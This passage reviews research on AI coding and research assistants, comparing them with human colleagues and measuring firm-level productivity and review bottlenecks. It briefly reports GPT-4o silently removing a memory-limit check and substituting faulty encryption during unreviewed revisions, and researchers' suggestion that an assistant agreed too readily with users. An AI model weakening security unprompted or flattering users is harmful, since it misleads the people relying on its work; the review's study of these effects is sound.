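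The first problem concerned atoms whose lowest energy level has three sublevels, labelled −1, 0 and +1, with a third of the atoms initially in each. Polarised light keeps lifting atoms out of some states until they fall into a "dark" state, which the light cannot empty. The question was what share of the atoms ends up in each sublevel. The model answered 0, 1 and 0, as most physicists do at first. The answer is wrong because there is a second dark state, which combines −1 and +1 in equal parts.

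The physicists knew the right answer and led the model to it:

1. They asked it to solve the same problem with the sublevels defined along the direction of the light's polarisation. Described this way, only the middle sublevel absorbs light, so it empties and half the atoms end up in each of the other two. The model got this right.
2. They asked it to write the result as a density matrix, which describes the state of the atoms in full, and convert it back to the original description. This gives 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.
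3. They pointed out that this matrix differed from the one the model had first given, and the model acknowledged its mistake.

This was a good check, since the outcome of an experiment can't depend on which direction a physicist uses to label the sublevels. But the people who chose the check already knew the first answer was wrong. A researcher who shared the model's misconception might not have looked for a problem.

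In the second problem, a field drives atoms back and forth between two states, A and B, while atoms also decay out of them. Gemini handled three of the four cases correctly. In the fourth, both states decay quickly at the same rate Γ, and the share of atoms in B at time t is

e^(−Γt) × sin²(Ωt/2)

where Ω measures how strongly the field drives the atoms. The oscillation is still there under the decay, and multiplying the measurements by e^(Γt) recovers it. Gemini missed this, which physicists call the Burshtein effect. While Pandey and colleagues were trying to talk it through the mistake, an updated model came out and solved the problem at the first attempt. The improvement came from a better model, not from refinement.

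The third problem, which has no settled solution, is when a gas of atoms can emit laser light without mirrors, at the same frequency as the light that powers it. One laboratory had reported such light travelling backwards, and another could not reproduce it. The model did not give a definite answer, but when the physicists asked for help designing an experiment, it gave detailed advice, which they compared to that of an experienced colleague. They did not report running the experiment, so their own opinion of the advice was the only check on it.

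Pandey and colleagues felt that a discussion that normally takes days could take less than an hour, but said they had not tried to quantify this. Elsewhere in the paper, they give their impression, also unmeasured, that the time falls from days to minutes, or from "months and years" to minutes.

Even so, the report has some value as evidence. The physicists published the dialogues, so readers can see which errors the models made and how they responded to correction. One such case is enough to show that a model can repair a subtle mistake under expert guidance. Readers can't tell from it how often this works, because the physicists picked the problems and knew two of the answers.

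The time saving is harder to judge, since nobody timed a similar discussion between colleagues. The developers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Users would be less likely to be mistaken about a cut from days to an hour than about a gain of 20 percent, but enthusiastic users may remember their best conversations and forget the unproductive ones.

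### Quality after each round

Another round of revision can introduce errors as well as fix them. Suppose, with invented figures, that each revision fixes a faulty program 20 percent of the time and breaks a working one 10 percent of the time. If nobody checks the results, the share of working programs moves towards 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or 67 percent, whatever the starting share. A user with a perfect test can keep any version that works, so the share can only rise.

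| Share of programs that work | At the start | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak start, no check | 50% | 64% | 66% |
| Strong start, no check | 90% | 71% | 67% |
| Weak start, perfect test | 50% | 84% | 95% |
| Strong start, perfect test | 90% | 97% | 99% |

Unchecked revision therefore improves a weak first attempt until the gains level off, and it makes a strong one worse. Real models behave less regularly, but experiments have found gains, plateaus and declines.

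Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, tested four models over 12 rounds of refinement on 50 tasks each in coding, mathematics and scientific ideas. Some instructions were vague, such as "improve it", and others named a goal, such as speed or readability.

In coding, the stronger models did best on their first answer. Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests up to 90 percent of the time in the first round, but pass rates often fell to almost zero by the fourth. Under vague instructions, its code grew more than fortyfold. The experiment's design probably made the drop steeper than it would be in normal use. After the first round, the model received only its last answer and a one-line instruction, without the original problem, which would stay in the conversation in an ordinary chat. It could therefore easily remove something the tests required.

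On hard olympiad mathematics problems, by contrast, Claude's accuracy rose from 32 to 45 percent over the 12 rounds, and that of the small model Llama 3.1 8B rose from 7 to 41 percent. Asking the model to explain each step in more detail worked best, raising Llama's accuracy to 82 percent. That score is surprisingly high for such a small model, and grading errors may account for some of it, because another language model graded the answers against the correct solutions.

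Requests for novelty made early versions of scientific ideas more original but later ones less feasible. Requests for practicality brought Claude's ideas close to the top score for clarity and feasibility by the eighth round. Javaji and colleagues recommend naming a specific goal and restarting if correct code doesn't appear within the first few rounds.

Repeated revision can also introduce faults that ordinary tests miss. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten programs in which scanning tools and experts had found no security flaws. GPT-4o revised each program ten times under each of four kinds of instruction, with no human review between revisions.

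| Instruction | Security flaws found | Critical flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make it more efficient | 124 | 37 |
| "Improve" it, with no stated goal | 67 | 14 |
| Make it more secure | 38 | 7 |

Programs averaged 2.1 flaws after the first round and 6.2 in the last three rounds. After five rounds, critical flaws had increased by 37.6 percent. In one program, the first request for efficiency led the model to remove a check that kept the program within its allotted memory. Even when told to improve security, the model sometimes replaced standard encryption functions with faulty ones of its own.

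The experiment shows that a program that has passed a security review needs another one after the assistant changes it. It doesn't show that revising ordinary code, which often has flaws already, makes it less secure on balance. Every program in the experiment started with no known flaws, so revision could add flaws but not reduce their number.

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) reports a similar problem in 96 series of revisions, also with GPT-4o. Security got worse in 28.6 percent of cases even when the prompt explicitly included it as a requirement. The paper suggests that the model gradually drifts from a security requirement that exists only in the prompt because it is also optimizing for speed, features and readability. Newer models may do better, but neither experiment tested them.

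### Tests and opinions

Javaji and colleagues and Shukla and colleagues tested or scanned every version but did not give the results to the model. Their findings are therefore about loops that rely on the model's own judgement. They did not measure how much it would help to show the model a failed test, as coding agents now routinely do.

A model's assessment of its own work can still be useful. Javaji and colleagues cite a study by Madaan and colleagues in which models improved their answers by 5 to 40 percentage points by criticising and revising them. But they also cite Krishna and colleagues, who found that asking a model whether it was sure made it less accurate. Unlike a specific criticism, that question contains no information about what to change in the answer.

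The user's opinion is another possible check. In *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*, Hu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) ran 20 experiments with 737 people on vibe coding, in which people describe the software they want in ordinary language and AI writes it. High-level instructions from people worked well, while instructions from AI often made performance collapse. Groups that combined people and AI did best when people gave the instructions and AI evaluated the versions. On tasks like these, a user may therefore contribute more by deciding what to change next than by grading every version.

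A persuasive explanation from the assistant can change someone's opinion but not the result of a test. The engineer can also use test results to decide when to stop and which earlier version to go back to. If she times the order page after every change, she can discard a revision that makes it slower. In a company, a colleague's code review is another outside check, though waiting for it makes the round longer.

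But a test covers only what it measures. The program that lost its memory check might well have passed a speed test. The engineer would need a separate test to check that her faster page still shows customers only their own orders.

Users sometimes give a tool the wrong requirements. In *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation*, Gmeiner, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave 20 mechanical engineers an Autodesk tool that generates parts from a list of requirements. To design an engine bracket, the engineers had to enter the forces it must withstand before the tool ran its calculations. If they entered the wrong forces, the tool would design the part for those forces instead of the real ones. Such calculations can also be slow and expensive, which makes trial and error difficult.

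Some of the engineers had help from a voice assistant, which was really a person asking questions or suggesting that they sketch the forces first. These engineers produced more feasible designs than those without the assistant. But questions alone helped less once an engineer had settled on a wrong assumption.

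## Experiments that compare an AI assistant with a human colleague

To compare an assistant with a colleague, an experiment needs some people working alone, some with a colleague and some with an assistant. A fourth group with both shows whether a colleague still adds anything once the assistant is there. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with all four groups at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble.

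### The Procter & Gamble experiment

Between May and July 2024, 791 employees in research and commercial jobs took part in one-day online workshops, and 776 of them completed every survey. They worked on real problems from their own business units, such as how to get people to try a type of product they had never used. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an assistant built on GPT-4. Each person or pair wrote down five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. Evaluators scored each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing which group it came from.

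| Group | Proposals | Quality (standard deviations above working alone without AI) | Change in time | Share in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 154 | 0 | – | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 115 | 0.24 | No clear difference | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | 155 | 0.37 | −16.4% | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | 126 | 0.39 | −12.7% | 15.0% |

Participants were randomly assigned to work with or without a partner and with or without AI, so the table shows the effect of adding either one to the same job. Pairs are also a fair comparison for the assistant, since production blocking seems to hinder them little. But every pair combined a researcher with a commercial employee, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a second person from that of a second specialism.

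All three groups had statistically significant gains in quality over people working alone without AI, but the differences between the three groups were not significant. Lone workers with AI scored 0.13 standard deviations higher than pairs without AI, with a confidence interval of about −0.09 to 0.35, based on the published standard errors. The assistant therefore appears to have matched the colleague on average quality, and it may have done better.

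For people who already had AI, working with a colleague raised the average quality of their work by only 0.02, with an interval from about −0.20 to 0.24. The data are therefore only just compatible with a gain as large as the one colleagues brought to people without AI. AI also did not clearly improve the work of pairs (p = 0.24).

Pairs with AI gained only 0.39, whereas the separate gains from a colleague and an assistant might add up to about 0.62 if the two contributed entirely different things. In the 2026 journal version, Dell'Acqua and colleagues take this shortfall as a sign that the assistant does some of what a colleague does. They suggest, as a rough illustration, that such help accounts for 60 percent of a lone worker's gain from AI. The shortfall could also be due to chance, or to a limit on how good an early proposal can look, whoever helped with it.

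A lone worker with AI used well under half as much staff time per proposal as a pair without AI. Pairs without AI took about as long as lone workers without it, so each of their proposals used about twice as much staff time. These time figures come from the 2025 working paper and are not in the main text of the journal version. The working paper also analyses the logarithm of time, which gives less weight to a few very long sessions. Those results imply larger time savings, of about 31 and 27 percent. None of these figures includes the hour of AI training, which was longer than the task itself for most people. A typical lone worker without AI spent about 25 minutes on the task.

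### Expertise from another department

Without AI, researchers working alone tended to write technical proposals and commercial staff market-oriented ones. With AI, the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. The assistant seems to have given researchers some of what a commercial colleague would tell them about how a product might sell.

Human partners may have done this less well. Proposals from pairs without AI still clustered towards the technical or the commercial end, perhaps because one partner dominated. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also describe these pairs as producing balanced solutions, which doesn't fit well with that result. However, the clustering was slight, as the pairs scored 0.564 on an index where evenly spread proposals would score about 0.556.

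A colleague's experience may matter more. When neither person in a pair regularly developed new products, working together raised quality by only 0.02 standard deviations over working alone. When at least one did, the gain was 0.31. AI raised the quality of inexperienced people's solo work by 0.32. The estimate for inexperienced pairs is very imprecise, with an interval from about −0.42 to 0.47, but it would make sense for a second novice to contribute less than an expert or an AI assistant.

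### Choosing ideas and producing the best ones

Each participant had to write exactly five ideas, so the experiment could not show whether AI increases the number of ideas. The ideas were better on average with AI, and the gap between each participant's best and worst idea stayed about the same.

Pairs without AI were the best at choosing which idea to develop. They picked their highest-rated idea about 50 percent of the time, compared with about 37 percent for people with AI and 20 percent for a random pick. In the best-of-n model, this corresponds to better judgement (a higher r). AI users still ended up with better ideas because their lists were better overall. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have agreed too readily with its users, while a human partner would have objected. They did not test this explanation, and participants may not have asked the assistant for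 help with choosing.

Procter & Gamble cared most about exceptional proposals. Pairs with AI were the only group significantly more likely than lone workers without AI to produce a proposal in the top tenth, with a difference of 9.2 percentage points. This is the best evidence in the experiment that a colleague is still useful to someone with AI, but it is fairly weak. Of the 126 pairs with AI, 19 reached the top tenth, compared with 12 of the 155 lone workers with AI. The difference between those two groups narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.061), so a few proposals could have changed the result.

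A company could also split up a pair and have both people work alone with AI. If their chances of success were independent, at least one of them would reach the top tenth 14.9 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as a pair with AI. The pair's advantage therefore disappears under this comparison, which is the one brainstorming researchers use. In practice, the figure for two separate workers might be slightly lower, because similar proposals written with AI tend to succeed or fail together. The company would also have to recognise the better proposal.

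Proposals written with AI were more alike than those written without it. The working paper measured this with embeddings, and the journal version mentions it in an endnote. GPT-4o's own answers to the same problems were even more alike, so people added some variety, even though AI had written more than three quarters of the sentences in many proposals. The journal version also reports that AI preserved variance, but this refers to quality scores, and ideas that differ in quality can still be similar in content.

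### Limits of the experiment

Twenty-two business and engineering students or recent graduates scored the proposals for quality, with about three ratings per proposal. Individual ratings agreed only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.2. Random disagreement makes small differences hard to detect but should not favour AI. However, if the raters shared a preference for long, polished text, their scores would favour AI. People working alone without AI wrote 381 words on average, and using AI added about 500 words.

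Dell'Acqua and colleagues respond that longer proposals did not score higher when people worked without AI, and that AI had already improved the short initial ideas. These findings make it unlikely that length explains the whole gain. But proposals written without AI were rarely as long as the AI-assisted ones, so they provide only limited evidence of how evaluators react to 900-word proposals.

Only the AI groups had an hour of training in prompting before the task, so the experiment measured the combined effect of the tool and the training. Only 38 percent of the participants in these groups used the prompts the researchers had recommended, and the others did equally well, so those prompts were probably not essential. The training may still have given people useful ways to think about the problem.

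The setting may also have put the human colleague at a disadvantage. Most partners did not know each other, met only online and worked together for less than a day. People who have worked together for years know each other's strengths and may find it easier to disagree. They may also have come to think alike, which would make a familiar partner less useful for new ideas. The task ended with an early proposal, so nobody had to build a product, find out why it failed and revise it.

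GPT-4 is far behind the models available in late 2026, and most participants had little practice with AI tools. A repeat with current models would probably favour the assistant more, but one with established teams might favour the colleague. It isn't clear how the comparison would change if a repeat used both.

### Human and AI partners for making advertisements

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) ran a larger comparison on a less technical job. They randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either a human partner or an agent running GPT-4o, and asked them to make as many good advertisements for a think tank's report as they could in 40 minutes. The agent could chat, edit text, and choose or generate images in a shared workspace. Participants weren't told whether their partner was human until afterwards, although some guessed.

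People with an AI partner made 50 percent more advertisements per worker than people with a human partner. The totals work out to about 5.8 advertisements for a person with AI and 7.7 for a human pair, so the pair made more, but with twice the labour. On a seven-point scale, AI partners raised the rating of the text by 0.32 and lowered the rating of the images by 0.14. When Ju and Aral ran 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, the advertisements from the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall.

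Nobody in this experiment worked alone, so it can't show whether human partners helped less than the AI or whether coordinating with them slowed people down so much that they would have made more advertisements by themselves. Sociable messages went with higher output in human pairs and lower output in teams with AI. The experiment did not randomly assign how sociable people were, so this is only a correlation, but it suggests that some talk that seems to waste time with an assistant is useful with a colleague.

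### Human pair programming as a benchmark

In pair programming, a well-studied form of collaboration, two developers share one computer, and usually one writes the code while the other reviews it and suggests improvements. *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (Welter, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2007 meta-analysis by Dybå and colleagues of 15 studies, which found that pairs finished sooner than lone programmers and produced better software, but used more working hours in total. The benefit was smaller for more expert programmers and more complex tasks.

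If an assistant saves a programmer as much time as a colleague would, using the assistant takes fewer working hours in total. To justify the extra hours, the colleague would have to improve the software more than the assistant does, or teach the programmer something useful for later work.

Most studies that directly compare an AI assistant with a human colleague in programming are small or loosely controlled. In a study by Imai, described by Welter and colleagues, participants wrote the game Minesweeper with a human partner or with Copilot. They added the most lines with Copilot but also deleted more, which Imai took as a sign of lower quality. Both counts are poor measures, since a programmer who tidies up code also deletes lines.

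Kuttal and colleagues replaced the human partner with an on-screen agent that asked questions and offered ideas. They found no significant difference in productivity or code quality, but the agent was bad at explaining logic and contributing original ideas. The study dates from 2021, so its finding about explanations probably doesn't apply to current assistants.

Fan and colleagues compared students who worked alone, with a human partner or with AI. Students with AI outperformed those working alone and were less anxious, while those with human partners felt the strongest sense of collaboration. The study was a quasi-experiment without full random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start.

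*Is AI the better programming partner?* (2023), a review by Ma, Wu and Koedinger, called for more research comparing AI with human programming partners. According to *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026), the review found mixed results, with human pairs better at sharing knowledge and AI better at generating code.

### Knowledge transfer with a partner and with Copilot

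Welter and colleagues looked more closely at how knowledge is shared. They randomly assigned 19 computer science students to work in pairs without AI or alone with Copilot, which gave six pairs and seven Copilot users. Everyone had 45 minutes to fill in missing functions in a small password manager. Most of these functions read from or wrote to a database. The pairs talked to each other, while the Copilot users thought aloud.

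The researchers divided the transcripts into episodes. An episode begins when someone expresses a need for knowledge or starts to share some, and it can end in five ways:

- **Assimilation:** the learner understands, for example by repeating the explanation in different words.
- **Trust:** the learner accepts the answer without fully understanding it.
- **Gave up:** the learner or the pair abandons the question.
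- **Lost sight:** something unrelated interrupts, and nobody returns to the question.
- **Unnecessary:** the question turns out not to matter.

Pairs averaged 35 episodes per session and Copilot users averaged 18. But if each episode had one learner, each member of a pair was learning in 17 or 18 of them on average, about as many as a Copilot user. The pairs discussed a wider range of topics, including the development tools and the task itself, while 84 percent of the Copilot episodes were about the code.

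Welter and colleagues count both assimilation and trust as successful transfer. By that standard, Copilot users had a success rate 12 percentage points higher than human pairs. But trust was more than twice as common with Copilot, and the share of episodes that ended in understanding did not differ significantly. Human pairs got distracted and lost sight of the question in about one in eight episodes, which almost never happened with Copilot.

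So the higher success rate does not show that Copilot users learned more. Accepting code without understanding it may be fine for a routine function, but it is a problem if the code is wrong. The method may also exaggerate the difference, because someone working alone has less reason to say "I get it" aloud than someone whose partner has just explained something. One person coded the transcripts, and four others checked only a sample.

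Most of the people using Copilot in the experiment did not know the database library and forgot the command that saves changes permanently. They had not asked about the command, but when Copilot suggested it in one function, they realised that other functions needed it too. A colleague watching them work might have pointed out the same thing.

This version of Copilot offered only inline suggestions. Many of the pairs' episodes were quick questions and answers, which a chat assistant could now handle. The study is therefore better evidence of the limits of inline suggestions than of the limits of current assistants.

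### Adding a colleague to an assistant

Since many programmers already have AI assistants, the practical question may be whether to work with a colleague as well. Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* with ten pairs of computer science students who already knew each other. Each student worked for 17 minutes in each of three conditions: alone with an assistant, with a partner and a shared assistant, and with a partner and a private assistant each. The order varied between participants. The assistant gave hints, sometimes unasked.

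| | Alone with AI | Pair, shared AI | Pair, private AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtasks completed (out of 3) | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Code written by AI | 23.1% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Felt responsible for understanding suggestions (1–7) | 2.8 | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| Remarks per session | 36 | 144 | 134 |

Students did not finish more with a partner, and the differences in the number of subtasks completed could easily be due to chance. Two students working separately with AI would have completed about 3.4 subtasks between them, compared with 1.5 for a pair.

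Students copied much less AI code when they had a partner. Some said they would have been embarrassed to depend on AI in front of someone else. The difference between conditions is statistically significant, but the estimate of 23.1 percent is very imprecise, with an interval from 4 to 67 percent. One pair that hardly talked still took 56 percent of its code from AI, so a partner's presence is not always enough to prevent heavy copying.

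Students also explained themselves more with a partner. Remarks that gave a reason for a proposal made up 3 to 5 percent of what they said with a partner and none when they worked alone with AI. One student reported that her partner caught mistakes she had not thought twice about. When students worked alone with the assistant, 35 percent of their remarks were requests for information, many as brief as asking what to do next.

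Daryanto and colleagues interpret this as better learning, and the students rated it that way. But the students took no test afterwards, and the rating scale measured collaborative learning, on which sessions with a partner have an obvious advantage. The experiment also had no group that worked with a partner but without AI. It shows that a colleague changes how students use an assistant, but not whether they learn more.

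### Which of a colleague's functions AI has matched

The evidence that an AI assistant can match a human colleague is strongest for the first draft of an idea. At Procter & Gamble, GPT-4 improved the quality of a lone professional's early proposal at least about as much as a colleague from another department did, and it covered that department's perspective. Positive feelings also rose by 0.46 standard deviations more among lone workers with AI than among lone workers without it, while pairs without AI showed a gain of 0.27 over the same baseline. Some of the gain with AI may have come from the pleasure of trying a new tool, since participants had signed up to learn about generative AI.

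The evidence that an assistant can match a human colleague is weaker for criticism. Human pairs chose their best idea more often, accepted fewer answers they did not understand and gave reasons for what they proposed. Each of these findings comes from a single experiment, two of them with about 20 students, and better models may already have narrowed the gap. An assistant can challenge a user's reasoning if asked, but the students in Daryanto and colleagues' study were careful partly because another person could see what they were doing. A more capable model would not necessarily have the same effect.

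None of these experiments tested the value of a colleague's knowledge of past work, such as remembering that last year's index slowed down new orders. The problems in the programming studies were new to everyone, so a partner had no history with the code to draw on. The Procter & Gamble employees may have had useful unwritten knowledge of their products, but the researchers did not measure what it contributed. They also gave the pairs a question to answer, so they did not test how often a colleague would notice when a question is the wrong one to ask.

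A fairer test for the online shop would compare two engineers, one who can ask a long-standing teammate and one whose agent can search the company's code, tickets and old discussions. It would need to last for months, because a colleague's explanation may help with a later problem and a bad design may take that long to cause trouble. It should also count the time the teammate spends helping and the work that the interruption delays.

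## Records from firms and code repositories

Experiments that last an hour or a day cannot show whether faster coding leads to more finished software. Company records are better for this because they follow the same teams for years. Chen and Stratton, economists at Harvard, used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The August 2026 version of their study covers about 300 million work events from 700,000 workers at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The events include code changes, calendar entries and updates in Jira, a program for assigning and tracking tasks.

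### Comparing earlier and later adopters

Firms were not randomly assigned to use AI, so Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted it at different times. Suppose Firm A starts using coding agents in March and Firm B in September. Between February and August, pull requests per engineer rise from 10 to 14 a month at Firm A and from 10 to 12 at Firm B. Without agents, Firm A would probably also have reached 12, so the estimated effect of the agents is two extra pull requests per engineer a month, a gain of about 17 percent. This method, called a staggered difference-in-differences design, combines many such comparisons across adoption dates and includes firms that never adopted.

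The method assumes that early and late adopters would have changed at the same pace without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because firms usually need security checks, legal approval and a pilot before they buy an AI tool, and these steps take longer at some firms for reasons unrelated to growth. But a firm with an urgent deadline might rush the approval and also push its engineers harder. The estimated effect of the agents would then include some of the effect of the extra work.

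The results cover whole firms, including engineers who never use the tool. If a fifth of a firm's engineers use agents and each of them doubles their output, the firm's total rises by only 20 percent. Chen and Stratton think this is probably why their estimates are lower than many other estimates.

### Code written and tasks finished

In *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, Woodruff (2026) summarises a newer version of the study, dated 14 November. That version covers 445 million events at 655 firms up to August 2026.

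| Change after a firm adopts AI | Assistants, August version | Agents, August version | Agents, November version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% (not significant) | +30% | +44% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% | – |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% | +35.7% |
| Jira tasks finished | No detectable rise | No detectable rise | +13.7% (borderline) |

A Jira task counts as finished once the code for it is in use. In the August version, Chen and Stratton detected no increase in finished tasks or completed projects, and for agents they could rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. The November estimate is slightly above that limit. The newer data cover five more months, during which firms had better agents and more practice with them, so finished work may have started to rise. The change in the set of firms could also explain part of the difference. Even the higher estimate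 is little more than a third of the increase in pull requests.

Firms might also have finished the same number of tasks but made each one larger. To check this, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time. They also found no clear effect on jobs. The August data rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in total employment after firms adopted agents. The estimate for engineers is less precise, and a fall of up to 13.8 percent remains possible.

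An early version of the study found no significant increase in features shipped, and Jellyfish suggested several reasons for the gap in a post about it. Teams may spend the time they save on extra tests or on tidying old code. Many firms also use AI mainly for maintenance and backlogs of bugs, where mistakes are less risky. That could explain why they ship few extra features, but it explains the small rise in Jira tasks less well, because fixing a bug usually finishes a task too.

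### The review bottleneck

Chen and Stratton point to code review as the explanation. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code, mais pas davantage*, a French news article on the bottleneck, reports that review time rose 49 percent and requests for revision nearly doubled.

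The November figures Woodruff reports are somewhat higher. The time from submitting a pull request to getting it approved rose by 56.1 percent, so a change that used to take two days would now take about three. Reviewers took 59.9 percent longer to start, and the review itself took 58.5 percent longer. Comments per change rose by 38.6 percent.

Longer waits for review do not by themselves reduce output. If engineers submit a hundred changes a week and reviewers approve a hundred, the firm completes a hundred a week whether each one waits two days or three. Output falls behind submissions when the queue keeps growing, or when changes need so much rework that one task takes several pull requests. The evidence for a bottleneck is therefore the increase in pull requests and revisions, together with a much smaller rise in finished work.

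Waiting slows refinement. An agent at the online shop might test twenty versions of the order page in an afternoon, but the engineer could then wait three days for a colleague to tell her that the design has a problem. Cycles that involve a colleague have become longer, even though AI has shortened those within her own work.

Firms responded by moving people towards review. Woodruff reports an estimate by Chen and Stratton that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7 percent and labour spent on review rose by 43.4 percent. Pull requests rose by 35.7 percent, so review labour per pull request would have risen by only about 6 percent. Much of the extra review time probably went on waiting for replies and revised code.

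Adding reviewers quickly is hard because firms rely on people who know the code. In 82.8 percent of reviews, the reviewer was already familiar with the code, compared with an expected 17.2 percent if firms had picked reviewers at random. About 79 percent of the firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing.

Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most teams respond to large amounts of AI code by approving it without much reading. He changed his mind after seeing these results, partly because the number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly. He now thinks reviewers are catching poor changes and sending them back. This is plausible, but bug reports are an incomplete measure of quality, and the study has no data on outages. Firms that pay to analyse their engineering may also be more careful than most. In one of the study's 21 interviews,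 an engineer described outages caused by AI-written code and said the employer then began requiring senior approval for such code.

Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8 percent by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4 percent. These numbers depend heavily on the model, so they are better evidence of how much review matters in it than of how much software firms will produce. Woodruff worries that managers who see such forecasts will be tempted to weaken review, since approval times fall whether reviewers get better tools or stop reading carefully.

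### From lines of code to released software

Demirer and colleagues found an even larger gap among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They used public activity and Microsoft's usage data to identify when each developer adopted inline suggestions, agents supervised in real time, and agents that work in the background. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

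| Measure | Output as a multiple of the level without these tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

Developers wrote about 17 times as much code but released only 30 percent more software. Inline suggestions raised releases by 10 percent, and supervised agents raised them by 20 percent. If these effects are additive, background agents contributed little to releases, although they raised the total gain in commits from about 140 to 180 percent.

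The gain is much smaller when measured in files rather than lines of code, and there is another large drop from pull requests to projects. Background agents can produce a pull request by themselves, but in the model that Demirer and colleagues use, starting projects and releasing software still depend on people.

The model also shows how quickly the benefit of extra code runs out. Suppose that, before AI, a 1 percent increase in code would have raised the output of the next stage by θ percent. If AI multiplies the amount of code by A and people do the same amount of work at the next stage as before, output there is multiplied by

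(θ × A⁻³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)

The exponents follow from the estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25. With an invented θ of 0.5, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21 percent. Multiplying the code by ten raises output by 26 percent, and even unlimited code would add almost nothing more. If the work then passes through another stage of the same kind, the 26 percent gain shrinks to about 10 percent. Firms can do better by moving people from coding to review, as those in Chen and Stratton's data seem to have done.

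The release of more applications has not led to more use of new ones so far. Demirer and colleagues tracked new applications on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. Since mid-2025, the number of new applications has grown sharply on the Apple and Chrome stores, less on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months has not risen on any of the four, and a growing share do not get even a modest number of users. The extra applications may be worse, or people may need longer to discover them.

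This was not a randomised trial, so developers may have adopted an agent just as they began a busy period. To reduce this problem, the researchers chose comparison developers who were similarly active at the matching date and over the previous 12 weeks. They also applied the same method to coding tools without AI, to check whether adopting any new tool would appear to raise output.

The gap could also be partly temporary. As Quartz (2026) points out, code written today may reach users weeks or months later, and background agents became widely available only in mid-2025. The study leaves out software that companies write for internal use. It also has no direct measure of quality, so a release that fixes a serious fault counts the same as one that changes a few colours.

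### AI companies' accounts of their own work

Staff describe a similar bottleneck even at AI companies, which might be expected to gain the most because they have early access to strong coding tools and many engineers who know how to use them. According to the technical publisher O'Reilly, Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that writing code and tests rarely slowed her team down any more, and that verification, code review and security had become the main constraints. A Google Cloud article likewise describes development becoming much faster and the constraint shifting to the people who review, test and integrate the code.

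These are individual accounts from companies that sell AI tools, and neither includes a comparison group. O'Reilly also cites records of 28 million runs from CircleCI, which provides automated building and testing to software teams. In those records, activity on separate working copies of code had surged, while the flow of changes into the main version was flat or falling.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The next month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more positive, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true, because a laboratory may need AI's help just to keep up its previous pace if improvements become harder to find. Neither statement measures the benefit, since nobody can observe how fast the laboratory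 would have moved without AI.

### Time, collaboration and new languages

AI may also change how developers divide their work. When GitHub launched Copilot in June 2022, it offered free access to developers on highly ranked open-source projects. Manuel Hoffmann and colleagues used this offer as a natural experiment, because a rule outside the developers' control helped determine who got the tool. The comparison is most convincing for developers on projects just above and just below the ranking cut-off, who should otherwise be similar.

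The researchers followed 187,000 developers from a year before the launch to two years after it. Eastwood reports in *Generative AI changes how employees spend their time* that developers initially spent about 44 percent of their time on coding and 37 percent on project management, such as reviewing contributions and handling support requests. With Copilot, the coding share rose by 12.4 percent and the project management share fell by 24.9 percent. If these are relative changes, coding rose to about 49 percent of developers' time and project management fell to about 28 percent. These shares are estimates, because GitHub records actions rather than hours.

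Collaboration with peers fell by nearly 80 percent. According to Eastwood, this happened because Copilot helped developers write more accurate code, so they had less need to settle problems with others. But Frank Nagle, one of the researchers, also describes a retreat from teamwork and asks whether it is good or bad if nobody needs a colleague's advice. Developers may have wasted less time, lost useful criticism, or both.

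This seems to conflict with the rise in review work at the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, but the tools and settings were different. Agents send colleagues whole changes to check, which the early Copilot did not do. Open-source developers can also choose to spend less time on other people's code, while a company can assign reviews to its staff.

Developers with Copilot also increased their cumulative exposure to new programming languages by nearly 22 percent. This is better evidence that AI encourages exploration than a before-and-after comparison would be, because GitHub's offer made access depend less on a developer's existing plans. Nagle describes the effect as "low-cost experimentation". But developers can try a language without learning it well, and the assistant may have written most of the unfamiliar code.

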